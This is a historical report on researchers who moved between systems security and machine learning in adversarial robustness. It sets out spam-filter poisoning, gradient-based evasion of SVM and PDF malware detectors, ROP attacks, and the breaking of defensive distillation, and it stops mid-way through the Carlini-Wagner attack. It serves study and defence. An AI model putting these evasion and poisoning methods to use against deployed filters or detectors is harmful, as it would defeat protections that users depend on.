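# Career Movement Between Systems Security and Machine Learning in Adversarial Robustness

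## The two fields and what counts as a move between them

Adversarial robustness is the study of how machine learning systems behave when someone tries to make them fail. For example, a spammer may reword an email until a filter lets it through, or a researcher may alter a photograph, too slightly for a viewer to notice, until an image classifier mistakes one object for another. People from two fields built the subject. Some trained in systems security, the study of how to attack and defend software, operating systems and networks, and then turned to attacking machine learning models. Others trained in machine learning (ML), the study of programs that learn rules from examples, and then took up the methods of security.

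The history that follows is organized around six cases. The first is research on spam and malware filters at Berkeley and at Cagliari in Sardinia in the 2000s. The second is David Wagner, a Berkeley security professor, and his student Nicholas Carlini. The third is Google Brain, Google's former deep learning group, and the fourth is Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson at Carnegie Mellon University. The last two are Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, and the security groups at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

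Researchers disagree about when work on adversarial robustness began. Many count from 2014, when a team showed that imperceptible changes to an image could fool a deep network. *Wild Patterns*, a survey by Biggio and Roli (2017), calls this a misconception and goes back to 2004, when work on spam showed that a few careful word changes could fool a simple filter. *SoK*, a survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), found the work scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with few attempts at a common vocabulary.

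### What each field studies

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described security as the mechanisms and techniques for controlling who may use or change a computer and what it stores. The requirement is negative because the system has to prevent every unauthorised action. A designer can easily show that the right password grants access, but it is much harder to show that no other way in exists. When testers of that era tried to break into general-purpose systems, they kept succeeding.

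Machine learning has a positive goal, to get as many answers right as possible. Papernot and colleagues describe the standard setting, in which a researcher collects examples with known answers, such as emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to bring its predictions closer to those answers. The researcher then measures accuracy on examples not used in training.

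That accuracy estimates an average. Suppose inputs x and correct answers y come from some fixed distribution D. The goal of training is to find a function h with a small expected loss, r(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is and E is the average over D. Because D is unknown, researchers average the loss over the n examples they have, (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), and rely on the two averages being close.

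An attacker can exploit this arrangement in two ways. First, the estimate is reliable only if the inputs in real use come from the same D as the examples, and an attacker can send inputs from elsewhere. Second, rare mistakes barely lower an average. A model can score 100% while failing on inputs that have zero probability under D, and an attacker will look for those inputs.

Security researchers cared about adversarial robustness because spam filters, malware scanners and intrusion detectors had come to use learned models, and attackers had every reason to evade them. Biggio and Roli warn that the learning component can then be the weakest link. ML researchers had a further reason that doesn't depend on an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists security as only one of three motives for evaluating robustness, alongside measuring worst-case behaviour and measuring progress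 towards human abilities. Small changes to images can reduce a model's accuracy to that of random guessing, even if it outperforms people on the unchanged images. This suggests that the model classifies images quite differently from people, a difference that its accuracy on ordinary images doesn't reveal.

### One email and the basic terms

Spammers misspelled suspicious words and added harmless ones to get past filters. Both tricks work on an invented filter that scores "winner" and "prize" +2 each, "meeting" −1 and every other word 0, and blocks any message with a total of 2 or more. An email containing "winner" and "prize" scores 4, so the filter blocks it. Changing "winner" to "w1nner", which isn't on the filter's list, lowers the score to 2, which is still too high. Adding "meeting" lowers it to 1, and the email gets through.

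This is evasion, an attack that changes the input to an already trained model. The reworded email is an adversarial example, an input someone altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong.

Poisoning is an attack that changes the data a model is trained on. If the filter recalculates its numbers every night from the mail that people keep, the spammer can send out harmless newsletters full of winners and prizes. Readers keep them, the numbers for those two words drift towards 0, and a month later the original spam gets through unchanged.

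We can't say whether the filter is "robust" without specifying the attacker. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and Roli's version extends a taxonomy that began at Berkeley, and it fits the email well.

The spammer may want to get one message delivered, or to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off. The framework divides what the spammer might know into the training data, the features (here, the words the filter counts), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A spammer who knows all four can calculate, without testing any messages, the smallest rewording that will get past the filter. A spammer who knows only that the filter counts words can collect similar mail, train a substitute filter and test rewordings on that. The spammer can change the message only in ways that keep it readable, just as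 a disguised virus still has to run.

The remaining term, "adaptive attack", causes the most trouble in practice. It means an attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to defeat. Suppose the filter's owner adds a spelling corrector. "W1nner" turns back into "winner", the reworded email scores 3, and the filter blocks it, so the defence works when tested against the old attack. But a spammer who knows about the corrector will stop misspelling and add "agenda" as well as "meeting", which brings the score back to 1.

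The same thing happens with neural networks. Many attacks on them follow the gradient, which shows what small change to the input would most increase the model's error. Some defences hide the gradient, which makes a weak model look strong. This effect is called gradient masking. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes how an attacker can get around it by building adversarial examples on a different model whose gradients are intact, then using them against the defended model. In the case Papernot illustrates, these examples did more damage than a direct attack on the defended model.

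Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still gets right under a stated attack. If a filter correctly classifies 99 of 100 messages, 50 of which are spam, and a spammer can reword all 50 so that they pass, the filter's robust accuracy is at most 50%. The result depends on the attack used. Biggio and Roli recommend testing with an attacker who knows everything, to find the worst case, but a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, even when the attacker has full knowledge.

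### The habits of each field around 2010

Security researchers assumed that the attacker knows the design. Cryptographers had assumed this since the nineteenth century, and in 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder made it a rule for computer systems, called open design. Under this rule, protection should depend on keys and passwords, which are easy to guard and change, and never on the attacker's ignorance. An open design also lets outsiders check it. Levchenko (2017) still showed students the page from the 1975 paper in *Principles*, a lecture for a university course in computer security.

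A footnote on that page says that people accustomed to military security accepted that a mechanism should stay secure even if its design is known, but some still wanted to keep the design secret because secrecy makes a break-in harder and raises the chance of catching the intruder.

They also judged by the worst case. If the requirement is that nobody gets in, one successful attack matters more than any number of properly handled requests, so a paper that only broke someone else's defence counted as a contribution. This made results hard to compare. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) criticizes the practice of testing a classifier's security by making up an attack and measuring its effect on one particular system. Researchers often had to start over for a new application.

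Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) describes a dispute over how to disclose software flaws. Most researchers told the vendor privately and published once a fix was out. Others published full details to everyone immediately, arguing that criminals might already know about the flaw and that publicity makes vendors hurry. The post describes no consensus on which practice kept users safer. It criticizes some vendors for using the word "responsible" to justify delaying repairs for years, and proposes a 60-day limit for critical flaws in widely used software. Google moved to a 90-day limit in 2015.

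One of those writers, Tavis Ormandy, had just published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it to Microsoft. According to iTnews, in *Google: Plug critical holes within 60 days*, Ormandy said in his defence that he had spent the five days trying to get Microsoft to agree to a fix within 60 days. That same week, Prince (2010) reported in *Microsoft Talks Security Vulnerability Disclosure*, Microsoft began promoting a different name for the practice, "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Coordinated disclosure now means privately telling the responsible party about a flaw and publishing it after an agreed time.

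ML researchers had no vendor to report a weakness to, because no one in particular is responsible for a general method. They judged a method by its average score on held-out data and compared methods on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with fixed scoring. This made new results easy to compare with old ones, which security researchers could rarely do. It also meant that a test could stay in use after it had served its purpose. *The Scientific Method in Practice* (Stodden, 2010) mentions a case from the neighbouring field of signal processing. The statistician David Donoho released test problems along with his code, and others then used them as a standard for purposes he had never intended.

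The habit people now most associate with machine learning, posting the paper and code as soon as they are ready, mostly developed after 2007. That year, sixteen prominent researchers complained in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues, 2007) that the field's implementations "are not openly shared". Stodden then surveyed American academics who had registered for NIPS, one of the two leading ML conferences. Of the 134 who replied, 74% were comfortable putting code online after publication, but only 21% before it, and only 26% would post a draft paper. Stodden also checked their websites and found code on 30% of them. The most common reason for withholding code was the time it takes to clean up and document. Only 23% of those she approached replied, and people who share their code were probably more willing to respond, so the true rates of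 sharing may have been lower.

Sutton and Gong (2017) searched arXiv, the main public repository for papers in the field, for 82,427 papers from 63 selective computer science conferences. They found under 1% of the 2007 papers there and 23% of the 2017 ones. In machine learning the 2017 share was over 60%, and at ICML, the other leading ML conference, authors had posted 48% of that year's papers before the conference accepted them. The count leaves out personal home pages, where many people had put their papers for years, so the 2007 figure understates how much was online. Security was slower to adopt arXiv. None of the three security conferences in the study appears on its list of 2017 venues with at least ten papers on arXiv, although about a third of all the venues had no data for that year yet.

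The date of a move matters as well as its direction. Someone who left security for machine learning in 2008 joined a field where most people didn't share their drafts, but by 2016 it was hard to keep up with the field without reading preprints.

### Classing a career

This report counts a person as security-trained if their doctoral work and first publications were in computer security, and as ML-trained if both were in machine learning. Later employers and publication venues show whether the person changed fields, and roughly when. If the doctorate and first publications were in different fields, the person counts as mixed and is not evidence of movement in either direction.

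The rule fits less well for a pattern-recognition engineer who works on spam. Biggio and Roli wrote *Wild Patterns* from a department of electrical and electronic engineering and published it in the journal *Pattern Recognition*. Neither name mentions security or machine learning. Pattern recognition is an engineering tradition of building classifiers, and its methods are those of machine learning. The rule goes by the methods a person learned and ignores the application, so such an engineer counts as ML-trained even if all their papers are about spam. This is debatable, because spam filtering involves an opponent from the start, and someone who begins there learns to think about attackers during their training. For that person, the distance between the fields is short, and any date for the move is close to arbitrary.

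A security professor who studies models presents the opposite difficulty. Patrick McDaniel, then at Pennsylvania State University, co-wrote *SoK*, which explains attacks in the terms of learning theory and ends with a theorem on the trade-off between accuracy and resilience. The paper's content might well place it in machine learning, but the rule is based on a researcher's doctorate and early papers. A professor who spent those years on network security therefore counts as security-trained, even after proving many theorems about models.

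An author's employer does not establish their field, as the career of McDaniel's co-author Nicolas Papernot shows. Papernot listed Penn State as his affiliation on *SoK* in 2016 and Google Brain on *A Marauder's Map* in 2018. He had moved from a university to an ML laboratory, but his subject had not changed. *A Marauder's Map* began as a talk at a workshop attached to a security conference, and it examines how each of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles applies to a learned model. Title pages list an author's employer but not their doctorate, so they are not enough to classify any of these four people.

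Biographies are good evidence of the order in which someone worked in the two fields, and of who they worked with and when. They are much weaker evidence of why a person works in a particular way. Papernot's use of the 1975 principles is probably a security habit carried into an ML laboratory, but anyone could have read the 1975 paper. The claim that a person carried a habit across becomes believable when the habit was common in the old field, was rare in the new one, and appears in that person's own papers around the time of the move. Even then, a colleague or a referee may have suggested it.

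The six cases are also limited to prominent people who left plenty of documents. Someone who crossed over in 2009, wrote two papers and then took a job at a bank would be almost impossible to find. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often people moved between the fields, or whether more went one way than the other. That would require something like the full list of conference papers that Sutton and Gong assembled, with a doctorate looked up for every author.

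## Spam and malware filters at Berkeley and Cagliari, 2004 to 2013

### Berkeley: from security to learning

At the University of California, Berkeley, two professors led the move into machine learning. Doug Tygar, a computer security researcher, counts as security-trained. Anthony Joseph worked on computer systems, the design of operating systems and networks, which borders on security. Their students Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and Benjamin Rubinstein are harder to classify, but they count as mixed because all three wrote doctoral theses on the security of learning algorithms, and their early papers already combined threat models with statistical learning theory.

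The group's first example was intrusion detection, the monitoring of a network for signs of a break-in. Experts used to write the detection rules by hand, but those rules often missed new kinds of intrusion, so researchers proposed learning them from recorded traffic. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked what happens when the intruder supplies some of that traffic. They assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and called this "a standard security practice". The assumption applies Saltzer and Schroeder's established principle of open design to a learner. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) added that they preferred overestimating the attacker's abilities to underestimating them, a common preference among security researchers.

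Both papers sort attacks along three axes. The influence axis separates causative attacks, also called poisoning attacks, which interfere with the model's training, from exploratory attacks, which evade the trained model or probe it for information.

The security violation axis describes the damage. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the filter, such as a spam message. An availability attack makes the filter unusable, usually by causing it to block too much harmless traffic. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks on a single message or user to indiscriminate attacks, in which any error by the filter helps the attacker. Positions on the different axes can be combined freely, which gives at least eight classes of attack.

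One of the 2010 paper's examples is a targeted causative integrity attack. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends harmless messages reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words can't tell the two apart. If it trains on the harmless version as good mail, it will let the pitch through.

At the time, most published attacks on spam filters were exploratory integrity attacks, in which the spammer rewords a message until it passes the filter. In 2008 the group tried another type from the taxonomy, a causative availability attack, on a filter in real use.

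### Poisoning SpamBayes

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), chose SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0, for words found only in good mail, and 1, for words found only in spam. Before smoothing, the score of a word w depends on how common it is in each kind of mail:

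P(w) = s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain w, and h is the share of good emails that do.

An invented mailbox holds 1,000 good emails and 1,000 spam emails. A supplier's name appears in 10 of the good emails and in no spam, so its score is 0, which is strong evidence of good mail. An attacker sends ten emails containing the name, and the filter's owner correctly files them as spam. The name is now in 10 of 1,010 spam emails, so s is 0.0099. It is still in 10 of 1,000 good emails, so h remains 0.01. The score becomes 0.0099 / 0.0199, or about 0.5, and the name no longer helps the filter tell good mail from spam. With thirty attack emails, the score would be 0.74, and the name would count against any message containing it.

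The spam score of a word that appears in 200 of the 1,000 good emails would reach only 0.05 after ten attack emails. The attack therefore works best on rarer words, such as names and jargon, and an attacker who doesn't know which of them the victim's mail contains can send them all.

The real filter also pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value, then combines up to 150 of the most telling scores into one number for the message. By default it labels a message good up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between.

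Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim would always label the attack emails as spam. The attack depends on that label being correct, so careful labelling does not prevent it. The spammer gains if the filter blocks so much good mail that the victim turns it off, or has to search the spam folder for lost messages and sees the advertisements there.

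The paper argues that an attack email should contain as many words as possible. Adding a word to the email doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. So an extra word can only help the attacker. The best attack email would contain every possible word, and a dictionary is a practical approximation.

The group tested two word lists on a public collection of real email, using 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. One list was an English dictionary of 98,568 words. The other, which did more damage, was the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, including slang and common misspellings. When 101 attack emails made up 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of good messages.

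The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, so at 1% they must have contained about three times as many. Anyone who checked the size of the emails would have noticed. The paper acknowledges this but argues that people notice the number of messages more readily.

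A narrower version of the attack is harder to spot. For example, a contractor who wants a competitor's bid filtered out could send spam containing the competitor's name, products and employees, words the bid is likely to use. In tests on 20 target emails, adding 300 attack emails to a mailbox of 5,000 changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets when the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words.

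The group also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before accepting an email for training, the defender trains a small filter with and without it and compares the results on 50 other messages. On average, each dictionary email reduced the number of good messages the filter correctly recognized by at least 6.8, and ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated them perfectly. RONI failed against the narrow attack because that attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet. The test was also small, and nobody had designed an attack with RONI in mind.

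People who ran spam filters already knew the basic idea. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The Berkeley paper added a threat model, an argument for which attack is best and a measurement of how much control the attacker needs.

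Mason (2008) forwarded the Berkeley abstract to the SpamBayes mailing list that April in a message titled *interesting paper* and suggested that RONI might be worth adopting. Van Gasse (2008) replied under the same title that he already did something similar by intuition when he had to train a filter by hand.

### Cagliari: from classifiers to attackers

Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli moved in the opposite direction, from pattern recognition toward security. Spam was one of the things they classified, and spam classifiers need revising as spammers adapt. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, which they wrote with Nelson, Rubinstein and Cagliari colleagues, describes how spammers began putting their text inside images in 2006. Filter designers responded with software that reads text in pictures, so the spammers added visual noise to defeat it. Researchers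 then trained classifiers on the images' visual features. Image spam later declined, but it was unclear whether the classifiers were the reason, since images also took more resources to make and send.

In that history, the designer always reacts to the last attack. Security guidelines recommend anticipating the next one, and the Cagliari group turned this advice into a method of testing. Their framework specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. It expresses the goal as a function for the attacker to minimize or maximize, an idea the group credits to Pavel Laskov, a researcher at Tübingen in Germany, and Marius Kloft. The attacker's knowledge determines whether the attacker can calculate this function exactly or has to estimate it, and the capability limits how far the attacker may change the data.

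The tester then raises the limit step by step and plots the classifier's performance against it, producing what Biggio and Roli call a security evaluation curve. Comparing these curves may show that the classifier with better accuracy on unmodified data loses accuracy faster under attack, so a designer might prefer the other. The group already knew from pattern recognition how to compare classifiers by plotting performance as one quantity varies, and it added the idea of an attacker from security.

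The attacker model came largely from Berkeley, first through papers and then through Nelson. He still gave a Berkeley address in 2010. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, lists him at Tübingen, where Laskov worked, and Rubinstein at Microsoft Research. Laskov knew the Berkeley group's work well, having co-edited the issue of the journal *Machine Learning* that carried their 2010 paper. By 2013 Nelson had moved to Potsdam and was still writing with Biggio.

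### The 2012 poisoning paper

The first joint result, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012), appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. The paper presented an attack on the support vector machine (SVM), one of the most popular classifiers of the time. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest training examples. The examples near the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, determine where it lies.

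The attacker adds one training example, x_c, with a deliberately wrong label, and wants to place it where it does the most harm. Harm here means the trained model's total loss on a separate set of examples,

L(x_c) = Σ_k max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k)),

where y_k is the correct label, +1 or −1, and f is the score from the SVM trained with x_c included. The difficulty is that f changes whenever x_c moves, because the SVM has to train again.

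Biggio, Nelson and Laskov solved this with a known property of SVMs. If a training example moves slightly, the best boundary shifts smoothly, provided that every example keeps the same role in determining it. The attacker can therefore calculate how a small movement of x_c will change the loss. The attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the other class's label and moves it a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The attacker then updates the SVM and repeats the move until the loss stops rising.

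They tried the attack on images of handwritten digits, with SVMs that distinguished 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Simply mislabelling an image had much less effect. However, the training sets had only 100 images, so one image was about 1% of the data, and results varied widely between runs. The attacker also knew the whole training set, an assumption they call generally unrealistic but defend as a worst case.

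The SpamBayes attack used knowledge of how one filter counts words. The 2012 attack followed a gradient, the same kind of calculation used to train models, to attack them. It applies to SVMs in general, whatever they classify, and the machine learning side contributed this generality. A year later, the same approach overturned a claim from Laskov's own group.

### A detector that looked robust

In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013), Nedim Šrndić and Laskov described their detector for malicious PDF files, which looked only at how a document's parts fit together, not at its content. In laboratory tests, the SVM version caught 99.9% of malicious files and wrongly flagged about 0.01% of harmless ones.

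They also attacked it themselves, assuming a strong attacker who knew the complete model and could add anything to a malicious file, but could not remove anything, since that might break the malicious code. A linear SVM, which adds up a fixed weight for each feature, was easy to evade because the attacker could keep inserting the feature with the most negative weight until the total dropped below the threshold.

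The same trick failed on an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to training files and so can draw a curved boundary. They then tried the strongest attack they could think of. They took the harmless file that the detector classified with the most confidence and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. The number of malicious files the detector missed rose from 28 to 30. The paper reports this increase as 0.025%, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%.

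The paper reports a 50% success rate for the same attack against the linear SVM. Elsewhere it reports that detection accuracy fell to about 50%, which would be worse. Half the test files were harmless, so that figure could mean that nearly every malicious file went undetected. On either reading, the two classifiers seemed to differ greatly in how well they resisted the attack.

Šrndić and Laskov admitted they had no rigorous explanation. They suspected that the RBF kernel hid the important features behind a transformation that is "mathematically hard to invert". They also suggested that a classifier may have to be harder to interpret in order to be robust.

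### The gradient attack

Biggio and Roli recall reading this and wondering what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. The answer appeared later in 2013, and Šrndić and Laskov were among its authors. The attack of Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), starts from a malicious file x⁰ and a classifier that calculates a score g(x), with negative scores meaning harmless. The attacker solves

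minimize g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much the file has changed and d_max is the most change allowed. A score just below zero would be enough to get through, but the defender could catch such a file by moving the threshold slightly. The attack therefore pushes the score as low as the limit permits.

1. Calculate the gradient of g at the current file, which shows the small change that would raise the score fastest.
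2. Take a short step in the opposite direction.
3. If the file has now changed by more than d_max, move it back to the nearest permitted point.
4. Repeat until a further step makes almost no difference.

For PDF files, the features were counts of about 100 keywords in the file's structure. The attacker could only increase these counts, for example by inserting comments or extra pages. Because the counts had to be whole numbers, the attacker chose the permitted change that best matched the gradient at each step.

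An attacker who can't see the model can train a substitute on similar files labelled by the real classifier, then run the method on the substitute. In the experiment, 100 files were enough to make this almost as effective as attacking with full knowledge.

Following the gradient can also lead to files unlike any the classifier saw in training, where the score may stop falling before it turns negative. The authors added a second term to the objective, which rewards files for resembling known harmless ones:

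F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ_i k((x − x_i)/h).

Here the x_i are n harmless files, k measures closeness to them, h sets how near a file must be to count as close, and λ sets the weight of the term. With λ = 0, the attack uses only the score.

The test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, with the threshold set so that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones. Adding between 5 and 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. RBF SVMs also failed, but only after more changes. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2018 survey, describes this as the first demonstration that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable to evasion.

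Neural networks looked much stronger at first, when the attack used only the score. Their gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), where g is here the network's output between 0 and 1. If the network gives a file a 99.9% probability of being malicious, this factor is about 0.001, and the attack has almost no slope to follow. For many files, it made no progress. The added term gave the attack a direction, and the networks then failed too. The name for this problem, gradient masking, became common several years later, but the paper already contains one way around it.

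### Why the robustness was illusory

The RBF transformation is hard to invert, as Šrndić and Laskov said, but an attacker doesn't need to invert it. The score is a sum of terms of the form exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), which anyone who has the model can differentiate in one line. The derivative shows which features to change in a given file.

Their copying attack did not use this. In a linear classifier, a harmless-looking feature lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the file contains, so copying many of them works well. With an RBF kernel, the effect of each added feature depends on the rest of the file, and features copied in bulk may do little or even raise the score. Biggio and Roli conclude that the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for nonlinear ones. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how a better attack would perform. Šrndić and Laskov gave their attacker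 full knowledge, but the attack was not adaptive.

The 2013 attack refuted the explanation that nonlinearity protects a classifier, but it did not show how their detector would have done, because the attack used keyword counts and the detector used structural paths. *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (2013), also from Cagliari, came closer to testing the detector's method. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto hid malicious content inside a harmless file rather than making a malicious file look harmless. The file already has a harmless structure, and they report that this easily defeats structural analysis.

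A year later, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov tested PDFrate, an online detector that others had built. It used 1,000 decision trees to give each uploaded file a probability of being malicious. With only part of the list of features, they modified 100 malicious files and lowered the scores from almost 100% to a median of about 33%. When they also knew the type of classifier and had its training data, the median fell to about 28%.

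PDFrate's designers had suggested defending it by adding examples of the expected attack to the training data. This worked against that attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against a different one. In about a year, Laskov's group had gone from reporting surprising robustness to breaking a live system, and the main change was in the attack.

### Why later researchers overlooked this work

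The team that fooled deep networks with altered images in 2014 had reached the idea independently, and much of the large literature that followed treated their paper as the start of the subject. Biggio has objected ever since, including in an October 2025 talk with a slide headed "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!"

Part of the explanation is that the two groups had different questions. According to Biggio and Roli, the deep learning team wanted to understand what their networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. They expected a meaningful change, such as a different background, and were surprised to find changes that people could barely see. The Cagliari group wanted to get malware past a detector, so they looked for the most convincing disguise within a limit on how much they could change the file. The changes didn't need to be invisible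 to people. Researchers interested in how networks recognize images would have had little reason to read a paper about PDF keywords.

The older papers also attacked different models, mostly SVMs and word-counting filters, which image researchers were abandoning after a deep network won the main image recognition contest in 2012. Even the 2013 paper's only image example, in which a 3 becomes a 7, used a linear SVM, although Biggio and Roli later described it as an attack on a nonlinear SVM.

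Obscurity only partly explains why machine learning researchers missed this work, since NIPS held a workshop on learning in adversarial environments in 2007 and the 2012 paper appeared at ICML. Security researchers missed it too. Biggio and Roli, who have a stake in the matter, found the 2014 date in recent papers from both computer security and computer vision.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he began attacking neural networks in 2016. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) admits that his best-known paper makes the field seem to begin in 2014, and that it discusses none of the early results because "I honestly hadn't read any of them". He points out that some earlier papers had the title "Adversarial Machine Learning". Tygar and Joseph, both professors at Berkeley, were co-authors of Huang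 and colleagues' paper of that name.

Carlini doubts that reading the earlier papers would have changed much, because his problems were different enough to need new methods. In the same essay, he says that he was doing "very similar things" to earlier work on SVMs and decision trees, and that deep learning made them exciting. The second remark fits the record better. Biggio and Roli list several ideas that deep learning researchers rediscovered, including attacks through a substitute model and repeated gradient steps with a limit on the total change. The 2013 paper contains both ideas, along with a warning that a neural network can look robust merely because its gradient is flat. That warning would have been useful to the researchers who soon proposed defences with this flaw.

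ICML gave the 2012 poisoning paper its Test of Time award in 2022, the year Carlini wrote his essay.

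## David Wagner and Nicholas Carlini, from software defences to neural networks

By 2017, David Wagner had published more than 100 papers and co-written two books on encryption and computer security. He had worked on the security of cellular networks, electronic voting systems and 802.11, the standard behind Wi-Fi, according to *Security and Machine Learning* (2017), the announcement of his talk at ACM CCS, a leading security conference.

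Wagner and Nicholas Carlini both count as security-trained, although Carlini's case is less clear-cut because he changed subject halfway through his doctorate. His early papers, which he wrote as Wagner's student at Berkeley, described attacks on defences for ordinary software.

### Breaking software defences

Many attacks on software start from a memory error, a bug that lets an attacker overwrite parts of a running program's memory. Operating systems usually prevent new code injected this way from running. Return-oriented programming (ROP) gets around this by reusing code the program already contains. The attacker chains together short fragments of that code to do something the programmer never intended.

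In *ROP is Still Dangerous*, Carlini and Wagner (2014) broke two recent defences, kBouncer and ROPecker, which try to detect these chains. The defences slowed programs down very little and worked with old software on existing hardware. Carlini and Wagner used new methods to disguise several ROP attacks from real incidents, and the defences no longer detected them. Both defences assumed that an attack would look different from normal execution, and an attacker who knew which differences mattered could remove them.

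Control-flow integrity, a stricter defence, blocks every jump within a program that isn't on a list drawn up in advance. Attacks had already defeated loose lists, but researchers believed that a precise one was secure. In *Control-Flow Bending* (2015), Carlini, Barresi and colleagues tested the strictest list that still lets a program work, and found weaknesses in that too. The defence checks each jump separately, so an attacker can string together permitted jumps in an order the program would never normally follow. Carlini and colleagues also argued that the usual measures don't show how well such defences work.

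Each paper identifies an assumption behind a published defence and presents an attack that violates it. USENIX Security, a leading security conference, published both.

### Hidden voice commands

The same conference published *Hidden Voice Commands* in 2016. Carlini, Wagner and six colleagues generated sounds that a speech recognizer treats as words but people don't hear as speech. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe how a video could play such a sound and make someone's phone open a malicious web page, which would then install malware.

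The target was now a learned model, but the goal was still an ordinary attack on a phone. The recognizers used older statistical methods rather than neural networks. Carlini and Wagner point out that the sounds weren't strictly adversarial examples, because they didn't resemble an original recording. Their next target was a neural network, and they again started from a published defence.

### Defensive distillation

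In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to protect image classifiers. The paper came mainly from computer science departments at Penn State and Wisconsin and appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a top security conference.

A classifier first calculates a raw score z for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

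softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The number T, called the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation works as follows:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record its probabilities for each training image. For example, it may be fairly sure that a handwritten digit is a 7 but leave some probability for a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, also at T = 100.
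4. Use the second network at T = 1.

The authors reasoned that the second network would be smoother, so that small changes to an image would barely affect its answer. They tested it on MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Distillation cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It had shrunk the gradients that the attack relied on by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

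In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the attack had failed. Training divides the raw scores by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. At T = 1 nothing divides them any more. If an ordinary network scores "7" five points above "1", it gives "1" a probability of about 0.7%, and a small change to the image shifts that figure noticeably. In the distilled network the gap is 500 points, and the probability of "1" is about 10⁻²¹⁷. A computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds both this probability and the gradient to zero. The same kind of flat slope had stalled the Cagliari group's attack on neural networks in 2013.

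The attacker can divide the scores by 100 again. With that change and two smaller ones, the old attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images against the distilled network, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against an undefended network, although Carlini and Wagner warn that they had tuned it for the distilled one.

That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that changes every pixel in a single step. Carlini and Wagner found that dividing the scores did not make this attack work against the defence, and they couldn't explain why. They had already started developing a stronger attack.

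### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The attack looks for the smallest change δ that makes a network assign an image x to a target class t. It solves

minimize ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The first part measures the size of the change. The second measures how far the network still is from choosing the target:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

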